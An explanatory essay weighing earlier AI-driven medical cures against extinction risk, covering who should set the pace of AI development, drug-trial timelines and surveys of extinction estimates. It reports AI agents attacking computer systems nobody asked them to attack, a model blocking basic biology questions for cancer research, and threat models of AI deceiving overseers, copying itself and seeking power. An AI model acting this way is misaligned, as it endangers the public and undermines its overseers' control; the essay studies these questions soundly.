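# Cures against extinction risk: who should decide how fast advanced AI is built

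## What is being decided, and what do the two sides claim?

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do most intellectual work, including scientific research, at least as well as human experts. Such systems might find cures for diseases that medicine cannot treat today, so building them five years sooner might save some people who would otherwise die of cancer in those years. But if companies build them before anyone knows how to keep them under control, they might kill everyone, including those patients.

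Many people expect advanced AI to bring both cures and serious dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also lists loss of control over AI systems and bioterrorism among the dangers. Some of the firmest advocates of restraint accept that it would delay cures. *Keep The Future Human*, which argues for building narrower AI tools for doctors and biologists, calls this delay "a real cost". The dispute is therefore mostly about how large the benefits and risks are and who gets to weigh them. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of the tradeoff, but these models cannot determine who should have the power to act on the results.

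### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It is more capable than the threshold for advanced AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People define superintelligence differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, reserves the word for AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United States. Their definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Fortune reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, “slow it down”’* (2026). A medical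 research system somewhat better than the best biologists might be legal under the treaty's definition and illegal under the bill's. Anyone who claims that a ban on superintelligence would prevent many cures, or none, therefore has to say which definition they mean.

Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, whether through loss of control or misuse. It is narrower than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Surveys often group extinction with outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose their say over the future, so their estimates may overstate the chance that everyone dies.

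The two proposed routes to extinction are loss of control and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, describes loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or never. This requires three conditions together. The systems need abilities that could defeat human control, such as deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans and copying themselves to other computers. They need a tendency to use those abilities, either because someone tells them to or because they are misaligned and pursue goals their developers did not intend. And people have to deploy them where they can do damage, for example with access to power grids or financial systems. The argument that this could lead to extinction, summarised in New Humanist's Winter 2025 issue, is that almost any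 goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles, and humans could be both a resource and an obstacle. Misuse is the simpler route, in which someone uses AI to make a weapon that could kill everyone, usually imagined as an engineered pathogen. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But a weapon that kills everyone would be much harder to make than one that kills many people. Experts also disagree about loss of control. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

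A pause is a halt in developing or deploying more capable systems. Pacing lets capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that progress under pacing would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

The question became urgent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post brought the subject into the national news, according to Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Days later Amodei called for slower progress, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Within nine hours Altman,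 Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### Who decides, and what happens by default

The debate tends to conflate two questions. The first is who decides how fast advanced AI is built. The second is whether, before a decision is made or when the decision-makers cannot agree, development proceeds until someone stops it or waits until someone allows it.

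Proposals differ on who should decide. Under technocratic governance, a small body chosen for its expertise decides and does not answer directly to voters. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with colleagues, have called for a step in this direction. New Humanist quotes their call for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". Mark Zuckerberg would leave the decision to company leaders. He wrote in September that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a pace that lets it train its models safely, as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Under the Sanders–Casar bill, elected politicians would decide, at least at first. Congress would write the ban itself and then hand the approval of other advanced systems to a new federal department. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang,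 Taiwan's first digital minister, want the public to decide. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments.

None of these answers determines the default. A panel of scientists could look at the number of people dying of diseases that are treatable in principle and tell the labs to hurry, while voters could look at the same figures and choose to halt. The table pairs each decision-maker with each default. Some entries describe real proposals, and others are hypothetical ones included to cover the remaining combinations.

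| Who decides | Development proceeds until stopped | Development waits for permission |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of experts | A panel judges earlier cures worth the risk and lets the labs run | An agency must license each new frontier model |
| Company leaders | Each lab sets its own pace, as Zuckerberg prefers | Labs agree to hold models back until outside evaluators approve them |
| An elected body | A legislature declines to pass binding limits | Congress passes the Sanders–Casar bill |
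| The public | Citizens vote for speed | Citizens vote to halt, and lift the halt only when persuaded |

Institutional control means any binding rule or authority over what companies build and how fast, whether experts, legislators or the public are in charge. Technocratic governance, or control by experts, is only one kind, so someone can oppose it and still want very strict rules. A voluntary promise among labs does not count, because a lab that breaks it faces no penalty.

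Whether development proceeds or waits by default may determine the outcome in more cases than the decision-makers do. Evidence about the risks of AI arrives slowly while the systems change quickly, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in useless rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. When proof is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses. If development proceeds by default, the lab can continue until critics show that its system is dangerous. If development waits for permission, the lab must first show that its system is safe, and patients must wait for any cures the system might help find.

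### The two arguments

The case against handing this choice to experts, and for letting progress proceed, runs roughly as follows.

1. A sound decision about the pace of advanced AI requires good estimates of the lives that speed would save and of the extinction risk it would add, and a judgement about how to trade them.
2. No small group of experts has the knowledge to make those estimates reliably.
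3. No small group of experts has a mandate to make that judgement on everyone else's behalf.
4. The members of any such group would have incentives, such as money, status or fear of blame, that pull them away from the public's interest.
5. A group that lacks the knowledge, the mandate and the incentives to decide well should not have the power to hold back a technology that could save many lives.
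6. If no such group should hold that power, development should go ahead by default, and people should deal with harms as they appear.
7. So progress should proceed.

Experts disagree enough about extinction risk to make it easy to doubt that any of them knows the answer. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives his own estimate of about 50% for the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all. Yann LeCun, one of the field's most prominent figures, thinks the danger is smaller than that of an asteroid strike, which New Humanist takes to mean well below 1%. When estimates differ by a factor of fifty or more, the choice of experts for a panel largely determines its conclusion.

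The point about mandate would apply even if the experts were right. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligence could ever govern people legitimately, draws on a line of political philosophy which holds that making better decisions does not by itself create a right to rule. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs but must still ask for consent. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, questioned the labs' incentives. He responded to their September declarations by daring them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they would not, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to bend regulation to its own advantage.

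The argument depends most on the sixth premise. If experts are unfit to decide, why should development go ahead rather than wait for someone fitter? Zuckerberg answers that AI companies already have reason to be careful because they face "significant liability" if their models do harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia goes further and says AI companies should "run as fast as they can". But the heads of the leading labs are themselves a small group with uncertain knowledge, no mandate and an enormous amount of money at stake. If those defects disqualify a panel of scientists, it is hard to see why a handful of chief executives should be exempt. The best reply is that no executive can force a choice on the others, and that each of them answers to customers and the courts. This is a decent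 reply, but only for harms that customers and courts would survive.

Those who want institutions to control the pace reason differently.

1. Rapid development of advanced AI creates a substantial risk of human extinction, and slower development under binding rules would reduce it.
2. Extinction is irreversible, so nobody could repair the mistake or learn from it.
3. Most of the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it and cannot opt out.
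4. Nobody may impose a substantial, irreversible risk on people who have not agreed to it unless some legitimate process authorises it, even for the sake of large benefits.
5. Competition keeps companies from slowing down enough by their own choice.
6. So institutions must control the pace of development with binding rules.

This argument has force even if the risk is far below Irving's 50%. Few people would let a neighbour run an experiment with a 2% chance of killing the whole street, however useful the result. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that a society that stopped building advanced AI would be unlikely to forget to start again. Some of the evidence of competitive pressure comes from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of leading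 AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone and calls on the US government to support international work on tools for a deliberate slowdown.

The premise about consent is weaker than it looks, because a woman with a fatal illness has not agreed to a delay in finding her cure either. Her death is as irreversible for her as extinction would be. Supporters of control can answer that the disease kills her, whereas a lab that caused extinction would itself be killing people, including her. This answer has some force, but it is weakest for people with only a few years left, who gain little from a safer future they will not see and might reasonably accept a gamble that their grandchildren would refuse.

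Measures against catastrophe may also do more harm than good. The book chapter *Democratising Risk* calls this "response risk" and finds many historical precedents. New Humanist raises a similar concern about emergency powers that outlast the fear that produced them. Neither objection refutes the claim that some binding rule is necessary, but both make it very important which rule is chosen and who controls it.

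The two sides' arguments conflict less than their conclusions do, because one is mainly about who decides and the other is mainly about the default. Someone can consistently think that neither a small body of experts nor companies should make this choice. Landemore and Tang hold that position, and Cremer and Kemp call for deliberative democratic processes in the study of catastrophe for similar reasons in *Democratising Risk* (2021), the earlier paper version of the chapter on response risk. Some proposals divide the power instead. A statement from October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute published with *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would forbid the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Under that rule, neither scientists nor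 the public could authorise superintelligence alone.

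## How much sooner could advanced AI bring cures, and which AI is needed?

The best-known forecast of what advanced AI could do for medicine is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 (quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*). He expected this to eliminate most cancers and to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases. The forecast assumes AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners, can use computers freely, and can work with millions of copies of themselves.

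Amodei notes that a tiny number of researchers make most of the big discoveries in biology, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. If so, AI that supplied far more skill would produce far more discoveries. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who annotated the essay, finds this argument very persuasive. But the same few researchers also tend to have the largest laboratories and the most money, so part of what looks like skill may be access to experiments, and AI can't copy a laboratory a million times. Amodei accepts some of this, and is very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in a single year.

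Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* similarly argues that anyone who expects humans to cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do the researchers' work. Every year of caution would therefore mean that people die whom earlier AI could have saved. Other industry leaders have made looser claims. Altman wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) collected several such statements and found them vague on specifics. Amodei has since conceded that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", in a post quoted in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*.

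### What AI had delivered by late 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Shape matters because most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein and changing what it does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold's creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting these shapes by computer. But a chemist who knows a protein's shape still doesn't know whether blocking that protein will help a patient. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), Emma Pierson, a professor who uses AI in medical research, points out that AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development.

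Drugs designed with AI have reached the last stage of human trials. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule that blocks it. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 71 patients received a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, usually falls as the disease advances. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 on placebo.

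That is encouraging, but the groups were very small. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is, run from 11 to 186 ml for the drug and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from those ranges puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, give or take about 125, so the difference could still be due to chance. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks each (McTiernan 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*), so full results can't arrive before autumn 2027.

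Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from the company Schrödinger that combines physical simulation with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on how broadly the term is used. In a phase 3 trial, 36.5% of patients who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% of those who took deucravacitinib, an older pill aimed at the same protein. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, attributes the gap to how precisely the molecule hits its target and how long it keeps working. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected to decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The pill is a real gain for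 patients, but it acts on a target that drug companies already knew and treats a disease that rarely kills.

AI has made its most striking medical gains in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. On 304 hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

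The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team. The study also did not measure whether any real patient got better. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at a Boston hospital. Even a perfect, early diagnosis has limited value for a disease with no cure, such as pulmonary fibrosis.

### From an idea to a patient

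A drug has to pass through several stages before it helps anyone. The table gives typical times and, for the stages in humans, the share of drugs that move on to the next stage. The figures for human trials and approval come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association that tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The figure for designing a molecule comes from Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, and the one for animal tests is a rough guide.

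| Stage | What has to happen | Typical time | Share that moves on | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers find a protein or process to act on | Varies, often many years | Unclear | Searches data for better candidates |
| Molecule | Chemists design a compound that acts on it | 2.5–4 years | Unclear | Cuts this to about 13 months at Insilico |
| Animal tests | Researchers look for toxicity and signs of benefit | 1–2 years | Unclear | May replace some tests with predictions |
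| Phase 1 | Doctors check safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% | Little so far |
| Phase 2 | Doctors look for benefit in patients | 3.6 years | 29% | Fewer failures, if the targets are better |
| Phase 3 | Doctors confirm benefit and look for rarer harms | 3.3 years | 58% | Faster recruitment, but not faster disease |
| Approval | A regulator reviews the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% | Faster paperwork |
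| Delivery | Someone makes, pays for and distributes the drug | Years to decades | Unclear | Little so far |

AI has most clearly sped up the design of molecules. Insilico's figures imply that this saves one and a half to three years of the roughly fifteen it takes to develop a drug. For its drug rentosertib, the company took about 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing a molecule, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. It announced that molecule in early 2021, but more than five years passed before the first phase 3 patient took it.

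AI could do more good by reducing failures. Multiplying the four success rates gives about 8%, so roughly thirteen drugs enter human trials for every one that reaches the market. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, often because the drug works on its target as intended but the target matters little to the disease. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) identifies the choice of target as the main constraint on drug development. She wants researchers to use AI to predict how human cells respond to any change that causes disease. If better targets doubled the success rate in phase 2, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield twice as many on the market. That would be a very large gain, but each drug would still take about ten years to get through trials and approval.

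Amodei argued in his 2024 essay that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large numbers of patients to see any benefit. Statistics support this up to a point, since a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. A trial with roughly 70 patients per group would detect a gap as large as zasocitinib's nine times in ten. Pfizer and BioNTech took a Covid vaccine from design to authorisation in under a year in 2020 because it worked very well, infections were common and the companies ran several stages in parallel.

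Safety testing is harder to speed up. Zasocitinib's phase 3 programme included nearly 3,000 patients, far more than were needed to show that the drug clears skin. Even if 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a certain side effect, it could still affect one person in a thousand. The only known way to rule out lower rates is to give the drug to more people. Some harms and benefits also take years to appear, so a six-week trial can't show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, no matter how well the drug is designed.

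These durations make it hard to believe that cures will reach patients in five years, the short end of Amodei's forecast. In his 2024 essay, Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, but in September 2026 he counted them from the time of writing. The average drug takes 10.5 years to get from its first human trial to approval, so most cures that reach patients by 2031 would have to be in trials already. Ten years is possible if regulators and companies shorten trials a great deal, or if the cure is a new use for a drug they have already tested. AI could also discover many cures by 2036 that most patients don't get until the 2040s.

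Pierson doubts the discoveries too. AI does best in chess, mathematics and coding, where a system can generate endless data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened. Cancer data are limited, come from slow experiments and show only imprecisely what is happening in the cell. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of the labs do. But progress could be slower than the lab heads expect and still be fast, and these doubts apply least to AI that can design better experiments as well as analyse old ones.

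### What a year of delay would cost

A good estimate of the deaths caused by delaying advanced AI is the number its cures would prevent each year, once doctors are using them, multiplied by the number of years the cures are delayed. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or 62 million a year, but a one-year delay in AI would cause 62 million deaths only if AI could prevent every death, for everyone, as soon as it existed.

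Injuries, violence and suicide cause about 8% of deaths worldwide. Infections, birth complications and malnutrition cause about another 18%, and many of those people die because they lack treatments that already exist. Excluding both groups leaves about 46 million deaths a year from chronic disease, mainly heart disease and cancer. This split is a little crude, since AI might well produce a better malaria vaccine, while many of the heart patients still counted also lack cheap drugs that already exist.

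Suppose that cures from advanced AI would prevent half of the remaining deaths, beyond those medicine would have prevented anyway. That may be too high, because many of the people who die are very old, and a woman of 88 who survives cancer may die of a stroke the next year. Suppose also that the cures reach only half of the people who need them. Drugs that cure hepatitis C have been on sale for over a decade, yet about 50 million people still have the infection. Finally, suppose that a year's delay in AI delays the cures by only six months, because clinical trials limit the pace most and researchers can keep working with the AI they already have.

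| Assumption | Deaths per year of delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 62 million |
| Leave out injuries, infections, birth complications and malnutrition | 46 million |
| Cures prevent half of the rest | 23 million |
| Cures reach half of those who need them | 11 million |
| A year's delay in AI delays cures by six months | 6 million |

The result is about 6 million deaths, a tenth of the raw total. If the cures have only an even chance of arriving at all, the expected total is half that. Other assumptions give very different results. If cures prevented 90% of chronic-disease deaths, reached everyone and were delayed by the full year, the total would be 41 million. If they prevented a fifth, reached a third of patients and were delayed by three months, it would be about 800,000, which is still more than malaria kills in a year. An optimist can also reject this approach because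 advanced AI might slow ageing itself, as Nick Bostrom assumes in his model of when to build superintelligence.

Who is harmed by a delay in advanced AI depends partly on how long its cures take to reach patients. If advanced AI would arrive in 2028 without the delay and in 2029 with it, and its cures take eight years to reach patients, the delay causes no deaths before 2036. Around 500 million people would die between 2028 and 2036 on either schedule. So it is a mistake to count the people dying today as victims of a pause, as advocates of speed often do. The exceptions include a better diagnosis or a new use for an approved drug, which could help someone within months. But for most new drugs, a delay harms the people who will be ill when the cures would first have arrived.

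### Do the cures need the dangerous systems?

All of this assumes that a limit on advanced AI would also hold back medical AI, which it might not. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, an idea known as differential technology development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built on it in 2023 with what he calls defensive acceleration. He wants rapid progress on tools that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and early detection of outbreaks. These would protect people from ordinary disease and make an engineered pathogen less dangerous.

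The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep The Future Human*, thinks AI is dangerous when it combines high intelligence, broad ability and the capacity to act without supervision. A tool with only one or two of these is much easier to control. AlphaFold is excellent at one task and does nothing until a scientist gives it a protein, so people don't generally worry that it will copy itself to other computers to avoid being switched off.

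Emilia Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) applies this to medicine. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. She lost her father to cancer more than ten years ago, as she said in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. She would fund the builders of specific tools for finding targets and designing drugs, rather than what she calls "general-purpose genies" in *AI vs Cancer*, a summary of her essay. The record so far gives her some support. Specialised software produced AlphaFold's structures, rentosertib and zasocitinib, and the prediction problem that Greka wants to solve is defined well enough for researchers to build a specialised tool for it.

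But general models now do much of the best work. MAI-DxO runs on general models from other companies, and much of its gain came from those models, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Pierson's doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data. Now they describe their ideas in plain English and AI does the rest, and one student recently brought her a discovery that AI had helped make. A specialised tool can predict how a molecule will bind, but somebody still has to decide which question to ask, notice the odd result and plan the next experiment. Amodei's tenfold speed-up depends on AI doing that work too. A ban on general systems would leave medicine with useful specialised tools, but it would rule out most of the additional scientific work he expects AI to do.

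This is a good reply to anyone who would give up general models altogether, but a weaker one to someone who would keep the present models and hold back their successors. OpenAI has already released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Pierson thinks that researchers have yet to take full advantage of the AI they have. A reader of *The costs of caution* similarly argued that there is a middle ground between pursuing AGI at full speed and stopping AI entirely. The case for or against a pause depends on how much the next generation of models would add to medicine, which nobody has measured.

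Building narrow AI also does little to stop deliberate misuse. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-design company took a model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and set it to search for them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The model had no goals of its own and could not have escaped human control. Knowledge of how to protect a lung cell overlaps with knowledge of how to destroy one, so an AI that is excellent at biology will have some of both.

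Restricting that knowledge can hurt medicine. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, it at first blocked answers to most basic questions about biology because it feared that someone might use the model to develop biological weapons. The company called the block temporary. Pierson writes that while the block lasted, the model was far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A company could lift such a block only for approved laboratories, but someone would then have to decide which laboratories to approve.

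Amodei wants developers to build general AI systems, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medicine. He argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because developers can change it by how they train, test and restrict their models. In September, he argued that companies could greatly reduce the risk by spending an extra year or two on safety research. On the assumptions in the table, a delay of that length would lead to roughly 6 to 11 million more deaths, most of them in the late 2030s. If the research reduced the risk much less than he expects, the delay would have little benefit to weigh against those deaths.

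Pierson, whom Amodei once mentored, knows that she could be one of them. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of several cancers, her mother had breast cancer at 45, and surgeons removed her ovaries this year, when she was 35. If curing cancer were the only result of more powerful AI, she writes, "I would cheer for their arrival". She hopes for delays because she expects many other results and thinks institutions are nowhere near ready for them. Her choice carries some weight because a year's delay could matter a great deal to her. She will be in her mid-forties, near the age at which her mother had cancer, when the cures in the example above start to reach patients. A patient with a year to live would probably die before any new drug arrived on either schedule.

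## Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction well enough to weigh it?

The estimate of six million deaths for each year of delay is rough, but it is based on a count of actual deaths. There is no such count for human extinction, so estimates of that risk have to rely on surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument, or individuals' opinions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

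### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each researcher got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for future AI advances in general, 5% for advances within the next 100 years, and 10% for humans failing to control advanced AI. The means were higher, at 14% to 19%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

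These answers don't fit together. Extinction from failing to control AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each question, and some may have read the one about control as assuming that hard-to-control AI would exist. But wording also changed the researchers' forecasts of progress. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking, and were much lower when people first saw example odds of rare events.

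Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so critics suspect that worried people were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. Selection can greatly affect results when nobody guards against it. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% to a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

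The survey refutes the claim that hardly anyone who works in AI takes extinction seriously, but it can't show that those who do are right. Some of the respondents' forecasts of AI progress have already been badly wrong. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

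Asking AI models doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. Language models learn from what people write, so their answer may mostly reflect the human debate.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of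 discussion, neither group had substantially changed the other's views.

The institute then tried to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

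The two groups disagreed more about how the world works and which arguments to trust than about particular facts. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly, and they distrusted long arguments. Test results in 2029 won't settle their disagreement about how far to trust a theory about 2060.

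Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of them, including four on AI progress:

| What happened | Chance the specialists gave it | Chance the superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
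| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the specialists were more over-optimistic about green technology. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the specialists' 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

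People who think AI could turn out very badly can still forecast its near-term progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group in which three-quarters put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%, and found its median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research mostly accurate. But predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting whether humanity survives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending these methods to distant events an open problem.

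The surprises do weaken any sceptical argument that relies on AI improving slowly. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. AI's mathematical ability in late 2026 looks much more like the rapid scenario, although robots are further from that level.

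### Multiplying the steps

A third method breaks the road to disaster into steps and estimates each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the period up to 2070, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible to build AI that can plan strategically and act on its plans (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use (40%).
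4. Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage (65%).
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of these figures is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Splitting the estimate into steps lets critics see exactly which step to challenge, but small errors in the steps compound. If every figure were a fifth lower, the result would be 1.3%, and if every figure were a fifth higher, with the last capped at 100%, it would be 13%.

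When several people's estimates are combined, the result also depends on how they are averaged. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is about 7%. The essay *Dissolving AI risk* used geometric means and arrived at about 1.6%, but readers objected that this method was harder to justify than the essay suggested.

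People who reject the extinction scenario altogether usually think one of its steps is nearly impossible. LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will choose what AI systems want. Many researchers partly agree. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. About 55% of respondents also thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

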